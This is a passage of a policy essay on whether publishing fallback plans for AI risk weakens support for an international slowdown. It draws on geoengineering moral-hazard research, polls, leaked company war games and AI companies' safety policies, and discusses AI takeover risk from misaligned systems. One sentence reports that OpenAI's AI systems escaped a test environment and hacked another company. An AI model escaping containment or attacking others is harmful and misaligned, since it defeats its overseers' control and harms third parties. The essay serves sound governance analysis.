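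They still conclude that there is no consistent effect, because the same messages gave different results when they asked for likes. When the complement advertisement for solar geoengineering asked for likes, it did better than the emissions advertisement among moderates, by 3.56% to 2.55%, and about as well among liberals. Sign-ups may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to moral hazard. Some readers may have scrolled past a technology they had never heard of. The substitute advertisements asked people to support work on the fallback itself, so those who refused may only have disliked the fallback. But the drop in sign-ups among liberals is large enough that an AI safety group that depends on supporters should be wary of leading its appeals with a fallback.

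### Does the wording matter?

How people describe a fallback seems to matter more than whether they mention it. Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, found that a very optimistic description of geoengineering, which suggested that "we wouldn't have to do much more", reduced support for emissions cuts among both conservatives and other Americans. According to Antoan and colleagues, a more moderate description in the same study did not have this effect.

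Carbon removal may be more likely to reassure people, since it sounds like cleaning up rather than tampering with the sky. Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR)*, surveyed 984 US adults and found that reading about some forms of it indirectly reduced support for climate policy. The reading made climate change seem less threatening, and people who felt less threatened supported climate policies less. This indirect effect does not establish that overall support fell, because the same text may have increased support in other ways. The same four researchers studied the question again in *Moral hazard or not* (2022), this time with a comparison group that also read about climate change. According to Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, the 2022 study found no moral hazard.

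Describing the main plan alongside the fallback may also help. In the survey by Antoan and colleagues, people who read about both geoengineering and emissions cuts became more confident that cutting emissions would limit warming. People who read only about geoengineering became slightly less confident, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. The AI Futures Project similarly published its company roadmap as a supplement to its plan for an international deal, though anyone can quote the roadmap alone.

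### What people expect others to do

Leaders may withhold a fallback because they expect people to slacken, even if few would. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) tested this with groups of five players in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*. Four "citizens" could pay into a shared fund, and everyone lost everything if the fund stayed below a set amount. The fifth player, the "policymaker", could not pay but could decide whether to use geoengineering, which had a 10% to 90% chance of preventing the disaster by itself. The citizens knew whether the policymaker had used it, but not its chance of success or whether it had worked.

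The citizens did not reduce their payments more than was reasonable, but the policymakers acted partly as if they expected excessive cuts, and sometimes held back a fallback that would have helped. People deciding whether to publish a fallback for AI risk could make the same mistake, since they too have to guess how others will react. Merk and Wagner suspect that policymakers' beliefs about public opinion may matter more than public opinion itself.

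*Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) describes another game, in which any member of a group of three could use geoengineering on behalf of the group at no cost. Players differed in how much of it they wanted, and too much was harmful. Heyen and Tavoni explain that the highest level anyone chose applied to everyone. Players spent more on cutting emissions when geoengineering was available, which suggests they wanted to give others less reason to use it. They still ended up with more geoengineering than was best for the group.

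In several of the theoretical models that Heyen and Tavoni review, one country can cool the planet cheaply but its neighbours would suffer from the side effects, so they may cut their emissions to make cooling less attractive. In one model, a small island state threatens to use geoengineering unless others join a climate agreement. The threat works only if the side effects would be bad enough to frighten the others but not so bad that the island would never go ahead. When countries are alike and the side effects are mild, geoengineering replaces some emissions cuts.

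A single AI company could also impose its fallback on everyone else, and other countries might prefer a treaty to letting it try. But they could also respond by building AI faster, whereas a country that fears another's geoengineering has no similar reason to increase its own emissions.

### Governments, companies and forecasts

Experiments on individuals leave out the people who make climate policy, so Bodansky and Parker look to the UK for evidence about them. In 2009 the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, published a detailed report on geoengineering and recommended spending £100 million on research. Parliament held an inquiry, and the government funded three research projects. A Conservative-led government, which might have preferred engineering to regulation, was in power for most of the following decade. Yet the projects ended in 2014, emissions fell by over 30% in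 the years after the report, and in 2019 the UK set a legally binding target of net zero emissions.

The report did not stop the UK from cutting emissions, though Bodansky and Parker admit that nobody can tell whether the cuts would have been deeper without it. The UK had passed its Climate Change Act in 2008, the year before the report, so cutting emissions was already a legal requirement when politicians learned about the fallback. AI companies face no comparable international law, and a fallback that hardly affects an existing commitment might still prevent a new one.

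Their other case is ocean iron fertilisation, a form of carbon removal in which ships spread iron to feed algae. The algae absorb carbon dioxide, and some of the carbon sinks when they die. In 1988 the method looked like a possible answer to global warming, and critics opposed field tests because they feared moral hazard. Scientists ran more than a dozen tests anyway. The results cast doubt on whether the method would work and raised concerns about side effects, and governments and funders then turned to other methods. Open testing removed a false reason for relying on the fallback. Bodansky and Parker accept that testing might have made matters worse if the method had worked well, and that research on solar geoengineering could turn out that way.

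Carbon removal has had a less visible effect on official forecasts. Markusson and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond doing both* that hardly anyone now openly proposes using carbon removal to make up for slow emissions cuts. But many scenarios from the UN's climate panel include large amounts of it later in the century, which allows a slower move away from fossil fuels. A government can then call its policies consistent with a temperature target without having the technology it will need. Surveys of voters' support for climate policy would not detect this, because nobody's attitude has to change. The same could happen with AI if a government's forecasts assumed that companies would pause at the right moment.

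Investors can also respond to a fallback before anyone uses it. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) presents an economic model of this response. Its title refers to a put option, a contract that limits an investor's losses if a price falls. In the model, everyone knows that geoengineering will begin once carbon dioxide passes a certain level. The carbon tax is therefore lower, which at first helps fossil fuels. If geoengineering is sure to continue once begun, research on clean energy and carbon removal also falls.

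In the model, research on carbon removal revives if geoengineering might suddenly stop, because only removal can get rid of the carbon that built up while geoengineering masked its warming. Under the model's standard assumptions, geoengineering still keeps this research below its normal level until carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, compared with about 430 today. These are calculations rather than observations, but they are about investment, where most of the money is, and they predict a larger effect than the surveys found.

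Companies that profit from delay have another reason to welcome a fallback. In *The Political Economy of Geoengineering as Plan B*, Gunderson (2018) asks whose interests the label "Plan B" serves. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* predicts that vested interests "will surely exploit" the technology as another reason to do too little. Gernot Wagner, who ran the Facebook experiments with Christine Merk, told Anthropocene Magazine (*Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action*, 2024) that public opinion often "matters a lot less than what vested interests want".

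### Personal backup plans and seat belts

In *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*, Shin and Milkman (2016) ran three experiments on people who make a backup plan for themselves. Participants unscrambled sentences to earn a reward, such as a free snack or permission to leave early. Those who first had to think of other ways to get free food or save time later that day, in case they failed, did worse. The researchers attribute much of the difference to motivation, because these participants wanted the reward less.

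*First Evidence for the Backup Plan Paradox*, which covers a separate set of experiments that included throwing a ball, reports a preliminary indication that backup plans can harm performance. But according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Backup Plans Backfire*, the psychologists Christopher Napolitano and Alexandra Freund argue that a backup plan can be a safety net in some cases and use resources unnecessarily in others. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research shows backup plans may keep you from achieving your goal* reports that Shin and Milkman do not expect the effect where success depends on luck or innate skill.

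In these experiments, the people who made the backup plan were the ones who tried less hard. If the same applies to AI, keeping a fallback secret would not stop its writers from losing some enthusiasm for a treaty. Shin suggests waiting to make a backup plan until you have done everything you can to reach the main goal. That would be risky for an AI company, which would then have little time left to prepare. An organisation could instead give the two plans to different people, so that those negotiating a treaty aren't also planning for its failure.

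Seat belts are a useful check on the size of risk compensation because researchers can count the deaths. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied US states as they introduced seat-belt laws, and reported in a 2003 paper that greater belt use reduced total road deaths, though by less than the federal road safety agency had estimated. They found no significant evidence that drivers who wore belts drove more carelessly and killed more people outside their cars. Any risk compensation was therefore too small to detect and did not cancel the benefit. However, a belt protects a driver almost every time it is needed, and nobody claims that the fallbacks for AI risk are that reliable.

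### What carries over to AI

The climate experiments are most relevant to how the public influences political will. Governments are more likely to negotiate an AI treaty if voters want one, and the evidence suggests that a frank account of a risky fallback would do little to change voters' minds, though an optimistic account might. Greenblatt and Larsen forecast a likely AI takeover in their roadmap, so it is closer to the descriptions that did not reduce support for emissions cuts than to the one that did.

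However, the public may react differently to the two kinds of fallback. Spraying sulphur into the sky is strange and alarming, and may persuade people that the problem is serious. A company that builds AI carefully and pauses for a few months sounds much more ordinary, and resembles what AI companies already say they do. Readers might find such a plan reassuring unless they also learned how badly its authors expect it to go. The climate studies also measured reactions to a short text, usually within minutes. Bodansky and Parker acknowledge that concern about geoengineering might fade as people get used to the idea, and the same could happen with an AI fallback that people hear about for years.

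Much less of this applies to the people whose effort matters most. A few companies and governments will decide how fast to develop AI, and they have far more at stake than participants in these studies, who had at most €10 to give up. Merk and colleagues say their results do not settle how policymakers or interest groups would behave. There is some evidence that experts are less likely to relax when a fallback exists. Merk and Wagner mention an earlier survey in which members of the public said they would relax in response to geoengineering but experts did not. AI company leaders are experts too, but unlike most climate scientists, they would profit from the fallback.

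The fallback is also more readily available to an AI company than to an oil company. Solar geoengineering is not ready to use, and an oil company that wanted to rely on it would have to wait for a government to build it. An AI company can begin today by continuing to develop AI, and leave the difficult part, the pause, until later.

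## What does a published fallback tell governments and the public?

The climate experiments measured how people react to the contents of a fallback, but governments may also react to its publication. Officials can't see what an expert believes, so they go by what the expert does, and an expert who spends months planning for a treaty's failure may look like one who has given up on it. Economists call such an act a signal because observers infer from it what the actor believes or intends. How much they should infer depends on whether experts who haven't given up on the treaty would also plan for its failure.

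### How much should a minister infer?

Suppose a group of experts recommends an international slowdown, and a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that they privately expect it to fail. Suppose also that experts who expect failure publish a fallback 80% of the time, while others publish one 40% of the time, since it can make sense to prepare for a failure one doesn't expect.

Of 100 such groups, 30 would be pessimists, and 24 of those would publish. The other 70 would be optimists, and 28 of those would publish. Pessimists would therefore make up 24 of the 52 groups that publish, so when a minister sees a published fallback, the chance that the group behind it is pessimistic rises from 30% to 46%. If almost every group published routinely, say 95% of pessimists and 90% of optimists, that chance would rise only to 31%.

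| Pessimists who publish | Optimists who publish | Chance of pessimism if a fallback appears | Chance of pessimism if none appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 46% | 12.5% |
| 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| 8% | 4% | 46% | 29% |
| 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |

The ratio between the two publishing rates determines how far the minister's figure rises. Pessimists are twice as likely as optimists to publish in both the 80%/40% row and the 8%/4% row, so a fallback has the same effect in each. When nearly everyone publishes, the ratio can't be far from one, and the minister learns little from a fallback. If a government required all its advisers to submit a fallback, it would learn nothing about their beliefs from the fact that they had submitted one.

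The last column shows why experts might keep quiet. At publication rates of 80% and 40%, a group that publishes nothing lowers the minister's figure to 12.5%. Silence has this effect only while pessimists usually publish. If they start hiding their fallbacks, silence stops being reassuring, and if nobody publishes, the minister's figure returns to 30%.

Publication also doesn't make a minister who knows the true rates more pessimistic on average. It makes some groups look worse and others better, but the average stays at 30%. Harm is more likely when the minister has the rates wrong. If optimists publish 40% of the time but the minister thinks it's only 10%, a published fallback raises the minister's estimate to 77% instead of 46%. Officials new to AI policy could easily make this mistake.

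Authors can try to correct the impression by writing that they still prefer the main plan, but so can pessimists. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a signal is convincing when it is easier for one kind of person to send than for another. In his example, employers can learn something from a degree if able people find it easier to get one. By the same reasoning, a group that keeps most of its staff and money on the treaty is more convincing than one that only praises it, because a group that expected the treaty to fail would see that as a waste.

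Some authors state their expectations outright. The AI Futures Project, for example, gives its own main plan a 5–20% chance. A minister who has read that figure learns hardly anything more about the group's expectations from its fallback roadmap, so any discouragement comes mainly from the forecast.

### Three conclusions readers may draw

A reader of a published fallback plan might conclude that the main plan is lost, that the danger is real, or that the authors know what they are doing. The same reader can draw all three conclusions, and each affects political will differently.

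Suppose a minister reads a published fallback and concludes that a catastrophe would be 50% worse than she had thought, and that each month of treaty negotiations is 20% less likely to prevent it. The expected benefit of a month's negotiation is the chance that it works multiplied by the loss it would avoid, so the benefit is now 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times what it was. She has more reason to negotiate, even though she has become more pessimistic. If she had concluded that the catastrophe would be only 10% worse, the benefit would have fallen to 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times its earlier value.

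The officials who would negotiate a slowdown are the most likely to conclude from a published fallback that a slowdown is no longer achievable, because they have to judge whether other governments will join. But they are also the people most used to planning for failure. The Pentagon has run war games for decades, and a defence official who has taken part in them has less reason than most to treat a contingency plan as an admission that the main plan will fail.

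The public seems more likely to conclude that the danger is real. In the German experiment on carbon offsets, far more people said reading about geoengineering had alarmed them than said it had reassured them. Many people are already worried about AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

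Whether readers think the authors are competent will depend partly on who the authors are. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 US adults, published by the campaigning nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asked whom people trusted for guidance on AI safety. University researchers, international bodies and nonprofit researchers were among the most trusted, though one person in five trusted nobody. A fallback from a university might therefore reassure more people than the same fallback from a company. The 15% of people who knew least about what AI can already do were an exception. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop expert-level AI, they most often chose the companies building it.

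Alarm can also turn into fatalism. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992 that frightened people try to reduce a danger if they think they can, and otherwise try to reduce their fear, for instance by denying the problem or avoiding the subject. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled the results of 127 articles and found that frightening messages were more effective when they also told people that they could do something useful. They found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired, which counts against the stronger claim that bad news makes people give up. Much of this research is about health, however, where a person can act alone by getting vaccinated or giving up smoking.

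A fallback plan for an AI company describes a threat but gives most readers nothing to do about it. Only a company's leaders and staff could carry out Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, for example. Voters can help most by supporting the main plan, so a public description of the fallback that left out the main plan would omit the part they could act on.

### What do voters want now?

Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, and a YouGov poll (2026) put it at 71% in early May. In late September, it was 64% in a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, as summarised in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The pollsters asked slightly different questions, so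 these figures don't establish a trend. In the September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly.

Support for a pause varies much more, depending on the options a poll offers. When Quinnipiac University gave people four options for what US companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on another September poll, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. But when Bryson Gillette had people rate each approach separately in autumn 2025, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until companies had proved their systems safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both.

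News reports often cite the higher kind of figure, as in the Common Dreams headline *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 63% supported an immediate pause. A minister could quote 68% as evidence that voters demand a pause, or Quinnipiac's 30% to avoid one. The safer reading is that a large majority wants AI development to slow down, and that a minority would stop it if slowing down were also an option.

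A published fallback can become one of the options people choose between. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 57% of voters wanted to ban a local data centre if no AI-specific rules would apply to it. When the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards, support for the ban dropped to 38%. Voters also preferred mandatory standards to a ban on AI by 66% to 21%. People may support a drastic policy mainly because they dislike the only alternative they have heard about, and some will switch when they hear about a milder policy.

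This risk is greater with some fallbacks than others. Voters in the same research preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and required reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%. A plan in which one company decides when to pause is therefore unlikely to win over many people who want a slowdown. The AI Futures Project's Plan C includes government guardrails, so it sounds much closer to what voters say they want. They might accept it without noticing how little it would delay development.

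Voters' wishes also have only a weak influence on governments. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to do a good job on AI, so people who want a slowdown have no obvious party to vote for. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, even though leaders of some AI companies have called for one. In the AP-NORC poll, just under half of adults thought competing with China should be a high priority, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control.

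### The companies' private rehearsals

AI companies have their own plans for things going wrong, and some became public without the companies' consent. On 9 October 2026, Axios reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately rehearsing the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. They expected the catastrophe to be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water, and they were preparing for the public and politicians to turn against them afterwards.

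The planning included red-teaming, in which people look for the ways a situation could go most badly wrong. Its main focus was a rush to educate members of Congress. The executives knew that regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but wanted to influence the laws and policies that US leaders would turn to after a disaster. They assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November midterm elections and move quickly to shut down AI. They also expected Democrats to struggle, for three reasons:

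- Many members of Congress are old and know little about AI.
- The economy depends heavily on spending on AI, so slowing it down could do serious damage.
- Anyone can already download powerful models, and most cybersecurity professionals think only other AI can counter them.

Curi wrote that many leading researchers and executives regard a major incident as inevitable, and that many industry insiders had told Axios they expected one within six to 12 months. Curi did not say the exercises assumed this timeline. OpenAI replied that its teams work through a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

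OpenAI presented the exercises as routine, the same thing that weakens the signal in the minister's example. Other outlets only partly accepted this. Within hours, Political Wire's *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026) quoted two sentences from Axios and added that no amount of preparation would save the companies from being broken up. Wilkins, writing for Futurism that afternoon, named only OpenAI in the headline. He quoted the company's reply but called it "nonchalant". Anthropic had offered no explanation, so he instead cited an earlier report that it was building a system to monitor protest movements against AI.

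Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) put inevitability in the headline and OpenAI's denial in the fifth paragraph. It also attributed to executives Curi's own prediction that the first serious harm would turn the public further against AI and its leaders. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, published the next day, acknowledged that companies often plan for emergencies, but its headline described "a runaway AI wreaking havoc", whereas Curi had allowed equally for a person misusing an ordinary model. Four days after the original story, Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Giants Prepare for a “Catastrophic AI Event” and the Revolt That Could Follow*, wrote that the companies were "quietly preparing" for a catastrophe that some of their executives considered inevitable.

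The exercises sent a signal even though the companies kept them private, because Axios reported on them under a headline that said the companies were plotting. If the companies had announced the work themselves, they could have described it as helping Congress prepare good laws for an emergency. It is unclear how much difference that would have made, since most Americans distrust the companies' leaders and might not have believed them. The AP-NORC poll can't show whether the story changed anyone's mind, because its interviews ended 11 days before the story appeared.

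The case is a limited guide to publishing fallbacks for two more reasons. The companies were preparing for the political consequences of a disaster, partly to protect themselves, whereas a fallback like the AI Futures Project's is meant to prevent an AI takeover. And we know about this case because the secret got out, so other companies or governments may have kept similar plans hidden for years.

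Whether to keep a fallback secret therefore depends on how likely a leak is and how much more damage it would do than publication. If a leak would do three times as much damage, secrecy is better only while the chance of a leak is below a third. Suppose 20 people know about the plan and each has a 2% chance of telling a reporter in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 33%. A small group might keep a plan quiet for a few months, but a plan that many staff have to rehearse is harder to hide.

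### Can calling a slowdown unlikely make it fail?

Some advocates of a slowdown worry that publishing low odds for it will lower them further. In the earlier example, a government would join only if it thought the others were more than 40% likely to do so. If respected experts put the chance at 50% and every government believes them, all the governments join, but if the experts say 35%, all of them stay out. The experts appear to have been right either way, even though the governments wanted the same thing in both cases.

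A forecast has this effect only if it moves governments across the threshold. Lowering the estimate from 80% to 65%, or from 20% to 5%, would change nothing in the example. Real governments have different thresholds, and few would rely on one group's forecast, so the effect is probably more gradual. It would be strongest for governments that were nearly ready to join.

Governments can also misread a forecast of whether a deal will happen as their chance of success if they try. Suppose a deal needs two governments to agree, and each has an independent 30% chance of being willing. The chance of a deal is then 9%, but a government that has decided it is willing has a 30% chance of getting one. If an offer from one side made the other more willing, the chance would be higher still. The AI Futures Project's 5–20% is an estimate of whether something like its deal will happen, so it understates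 the prospects of a government that has decided to try. Experts who want to avoid discouraging governments could publish both the overall chance of a deal and the chance if one government is willing.

Bryson Gillette's survey offers some evidence about whether ordinary people give up on a policy when they expect it to fail. In the survey, 75% thought someone would build AI as capable as human experts, and 67% thought someone would build superhuman AI. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, so at least three people in ten must have supported a pause while expecting superhuman AI. The people who knew most about current AI were the most likely to expect superhuman AI (77%, compared with 54% of those who knew least), and they were also more likely to support strong regulation. However, a pause was not among their three most popular approaches, whereas it came second among people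 who knew least. The survey can't show whether low expectations of success caused this difference. It is also limited as a guide to how governments would react, because supporting a policy in a survey takes a respondent no effort, while a minister has to use up time and political support to pursue it.

Low odds of a treaty can also go out of date quickly. The executives in Curi's report expected that a disaster would make Washington move fast, and a Democratic aide told her that the parties had worked together during COVID and the 2008 financial crisis. If officials read a fallback in a quiet year, decide that a treaty is hopeless and stop drafting one, they will have no treaty ready when political will suddenly rises. Authors can reduce this risk by saying what would change their estimate, such as a serious accident or an offer from China.

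Officials would have less reason to listen to experts who never discussed failure, even though that silence would avoid all these problems. An adviser's support is more informative when officials know the adviser sometimes withholds it. Suppose a minister thinks a proposed treaty has a 50% chance of being workable. One adviser recommends every treaty, so the minister learns nothing from the recommendation and the estimate stays at 50%. Another is known to recommend 90% of workable treaties and 30% of unworkable ones, so this adviser's recommendation raises the estimate to 75%.

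Research on persuasion gives this reply some support. Daniel O'Keefe reviewed experiments in 1999 and found that messages were more persuasive when they raised and answered objections than when they left them out. Outside advertising, raising objections without answering them made messages less persuasive than leaving them out. An expert who tells a minister that talks with China may collapse should therefore also explain why the talks are worth attempting and what the government could still do if they failed.

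## Does a published fallback excuse racing?

A minister may misread a fallback by accident, but an AI company that wants to keep building has a reason to misuse one. It can claim to be the careful company in the plan, even if it has done nothing to bring about the slowdown that the plan was a fallback for. Buterin sees this danger in Alexander's fallback, and critics of AI companies make similar complaints about safety policies and even safety research.

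### How the excuse would work

Suppose a respected researcher publishes a plan for developing AI as safely as possible during a race, and a company adopts it or announces a similar one. Racing now looks responsible, so people who might have objected keep quiet. Engineers stay in their jobs, investors don't ask for restraint, officials put off regulation, and other companies feel free to race too. Facing fewer objections, the company develops AI faster than it would otherwise have dared.

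This does harm only if several things are true:

- Objections would have slowed the company down if nobody had published the plan.
- The people who might object have heard of the plan, or of the company's version of it.
- They find it more reassuring than alarming, and they expect the company to follow it.
- The company has no other excuse that would work as well.
- The extra racing adds more danger than the plan removes.

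The fourth condition is hard to meet. A company that wants to race can also justify it by pointing to China, its competitors or the diseases AI might cure, and it could do so even if no safety researcher had published a fallback plan.

The last condition depends on how good the plan is and how likely a race was without it. Suppose the risk of an AI takeover is 30% if companies race without a plan and 1% if they slow down together. With a 40% chance of a race, the overall risk is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 1% = 12.6%. A plan that halves the risk from racing, to 15%, lowers the overall risk unless it raises the chance of a race above 83%. The table gives this threshold for other cases.

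| Chance of a race without the plan | Takeover risk in a race with the plan | Publication does harm if the chance of a race rises above |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15% | 83% |
| 40% | 25% | 48% |
| 80% | 15% | No level, since the plan helps even if a race becomes certain |
| 80% | 25% | 97% |

The charge is therefore most serious when a plan is weak and a slowdown still has a good chance. If a race is already likely, even a mediocre plan can do enough good to offset considerable use of it as an excuse. But these figures assume that companies follow the plan. If they only quote it, the danger of racing stays at 30%, and any increase in the chance of a race does harm with no offsetting benefit.

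### A plan its author regretted

In early 2023 Buck Shlegeris, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, gave a conference talk in San Francisco about how to align very powerful AI if it arrived soon. He imagined a company about to build AI that would transform the world. If the company refused to use its AI, a less careful developer might cause a catastrophe, which Shlegeris called inaction risk. Using the AI too freely might let it take over, which he called accident risk. He described how a company facing both risks might train and test its AI, how this could fail, and which research would help most.

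When he published the transcript, he added a preface saying that his attitude in the talk now seemed "way too blasé". He thought there was a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years. He considered it unacceptable for companies to impose so much risk on the world by themselves. He wrote that AI's benefits were very large, but not large enough to justify taking that risk to get them a decade sooner.

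He wished he had begun the talk by warning that this was "not the plan that humanity deserves". He thought almost any developer in such a position should work hard to find an alternative to deploying its dangerous models. The plan made sense only in dire circumstances, after a massive failure of coordination.

Shlegeris gave two reasons for having presented it anyway. First, he had mistakenly come to see 10–20% as low, because he used to think the risk was much higher and spent a lot of time arguing with people who still did. He noticed the error mostly through conversations with Greenblatt and with Beth Barnes, who was developing safety standards for AI companies. Second, he saw his job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they were in, and left it to others to prevent a bad one. In the talk he had considered only the one or two years in which AI would go from fairly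 unimportant to overwhelming, and treated problems outside that period as somebody else's.

By the time he wrote the preface, he had become more hopeful that companies could be much more careful. He thought people might aim for coordination that brought the risk down to about 1%, instead of settling for 10%. Companies could, for example, automate research over a decade rather than a year and demand much stronger arguments that their AI was safe. But he still expected them to do something even riskier than his plan, so he thought it was worth getting them to follow a plan at least as good as his, as well as looking for a better one.

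The case supports the first part of the charge. Shlegeris did not want to encourage a race, yet by his own account he made a plan with a terrible risk sound acceptable. He also told his audience that he would move between what companies would do and what they should do, which makes it easy to mistake a forecast for a recommendation. But he did not suggest that any company had sped up or any critic had relaxed because of the talk, so the case is not evidence for the later steps of the charge. His preface also offers a simple remedy, which is to give the estimate of risk and the conditions in which the plan makes sense before the plan, so that anyone who quotes it as an endorsement has to leave out its opening lines.

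### Safety policies that allow for reckless rivals

AI companies publish fallbacks of their own. Their safety policies describe the safeguards they intend to have in place before building or releasing more dangerous AI. Some also cover the case where a rival goes ahead without such safeguards.

OpenAI included a clause of this kind in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. If another leading developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer.

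Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, allowed a major loosening of the policy only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024 the company had added that it might also lower its safeguards in a much more ordinary situation, if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. In that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

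Both clauses assume that one more unsafe system adds little danger when one already exists. This is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from a rival's AI, OpenAI's AI achieves less by refusing. The assumption is much less convincing for AI takeover, because every misaligned system could attempt one. Suppose each unsafe developer has an independent 5% chance of losing control. The first adds 5 percentage points to the risk and the second adds 4.75. With five such developers, the chance that at least one loses control is about 23%.

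The duty to announce a change makes these clauses less useful as excuses. A company that loosened its safeguards would have to say so publicly, and staff, journalists and legislators could respond. If its fallback were secret, it could loosen its safeguards without anyone noticing.

A safety policy also reassures people only if they expect the company to follow it. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, an article for the campaign group ControlAI, Bilge (2026) notes that OpenAI's framework calls for halting development if a model reaches "critical" ability in cyberattacks. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could no longer rule this out for a coming model. It disclosed a two-week pause in one stage of training and kept its largest planned run of that stage on hold. The same month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed such dangers, which the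 company denied.

OpenAI did slow down when its published policy called for caution. But its AI systems had recently escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, and Bilge thinks OpenAI paused because it had little choice, so we can't tell how much the policy contributed.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic went further than a competitor clause and rewrote its main commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do.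 Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

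In the post that announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons from its experience of the old policy:

- The capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. The company's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous. Longer studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time researchers had finished them.
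- Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness than the company had hoped.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest safety requirements alone. A RAND report had found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the later requirements so loosely that it would always meet them. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put the competitive reason more bluntly, telling *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

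The new policy still contains commitments to delay, but they depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at this level has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
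| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first promise is close to the company fallback in Greenblatt's Plan C, in which the leading company uses its lead to work on safety. If CA23 is right that Anthropic will have less than a month of usable lead, this promise would provide very little time for that work. And none of the promises requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation in a race. Anthropic did clarify in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, even if the policy does not require it (Anthropic 2026, version history).

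This comes closer to the excuse argument than anything in Shlegeris's talk. A company has told its staff, investors and the public that continuing can be the responsible choice when others won't stop. In its defence, a pledge it no longer expected to keep would have misled the same people. Anthropic also promised regular Risk Reports, in which it intends to disclose the gap between its own measures and what it recommends for the industry. Disclosing a large gap could increase objections.

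However, Anthropic's own account of its influence counts against it. The company writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. If rivals copied the stricter policy, they might also copy the weaker one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes this as a vicious cycle, in which looser commitments speed up AI development and the faster pace leads companies to loosen their commitments again.

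### The charge against Anthropic

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public version of the charge. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They write that the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and "is not a safe AI company". They single out Anthropic because they think no other company uses a reputation for safety in this way.

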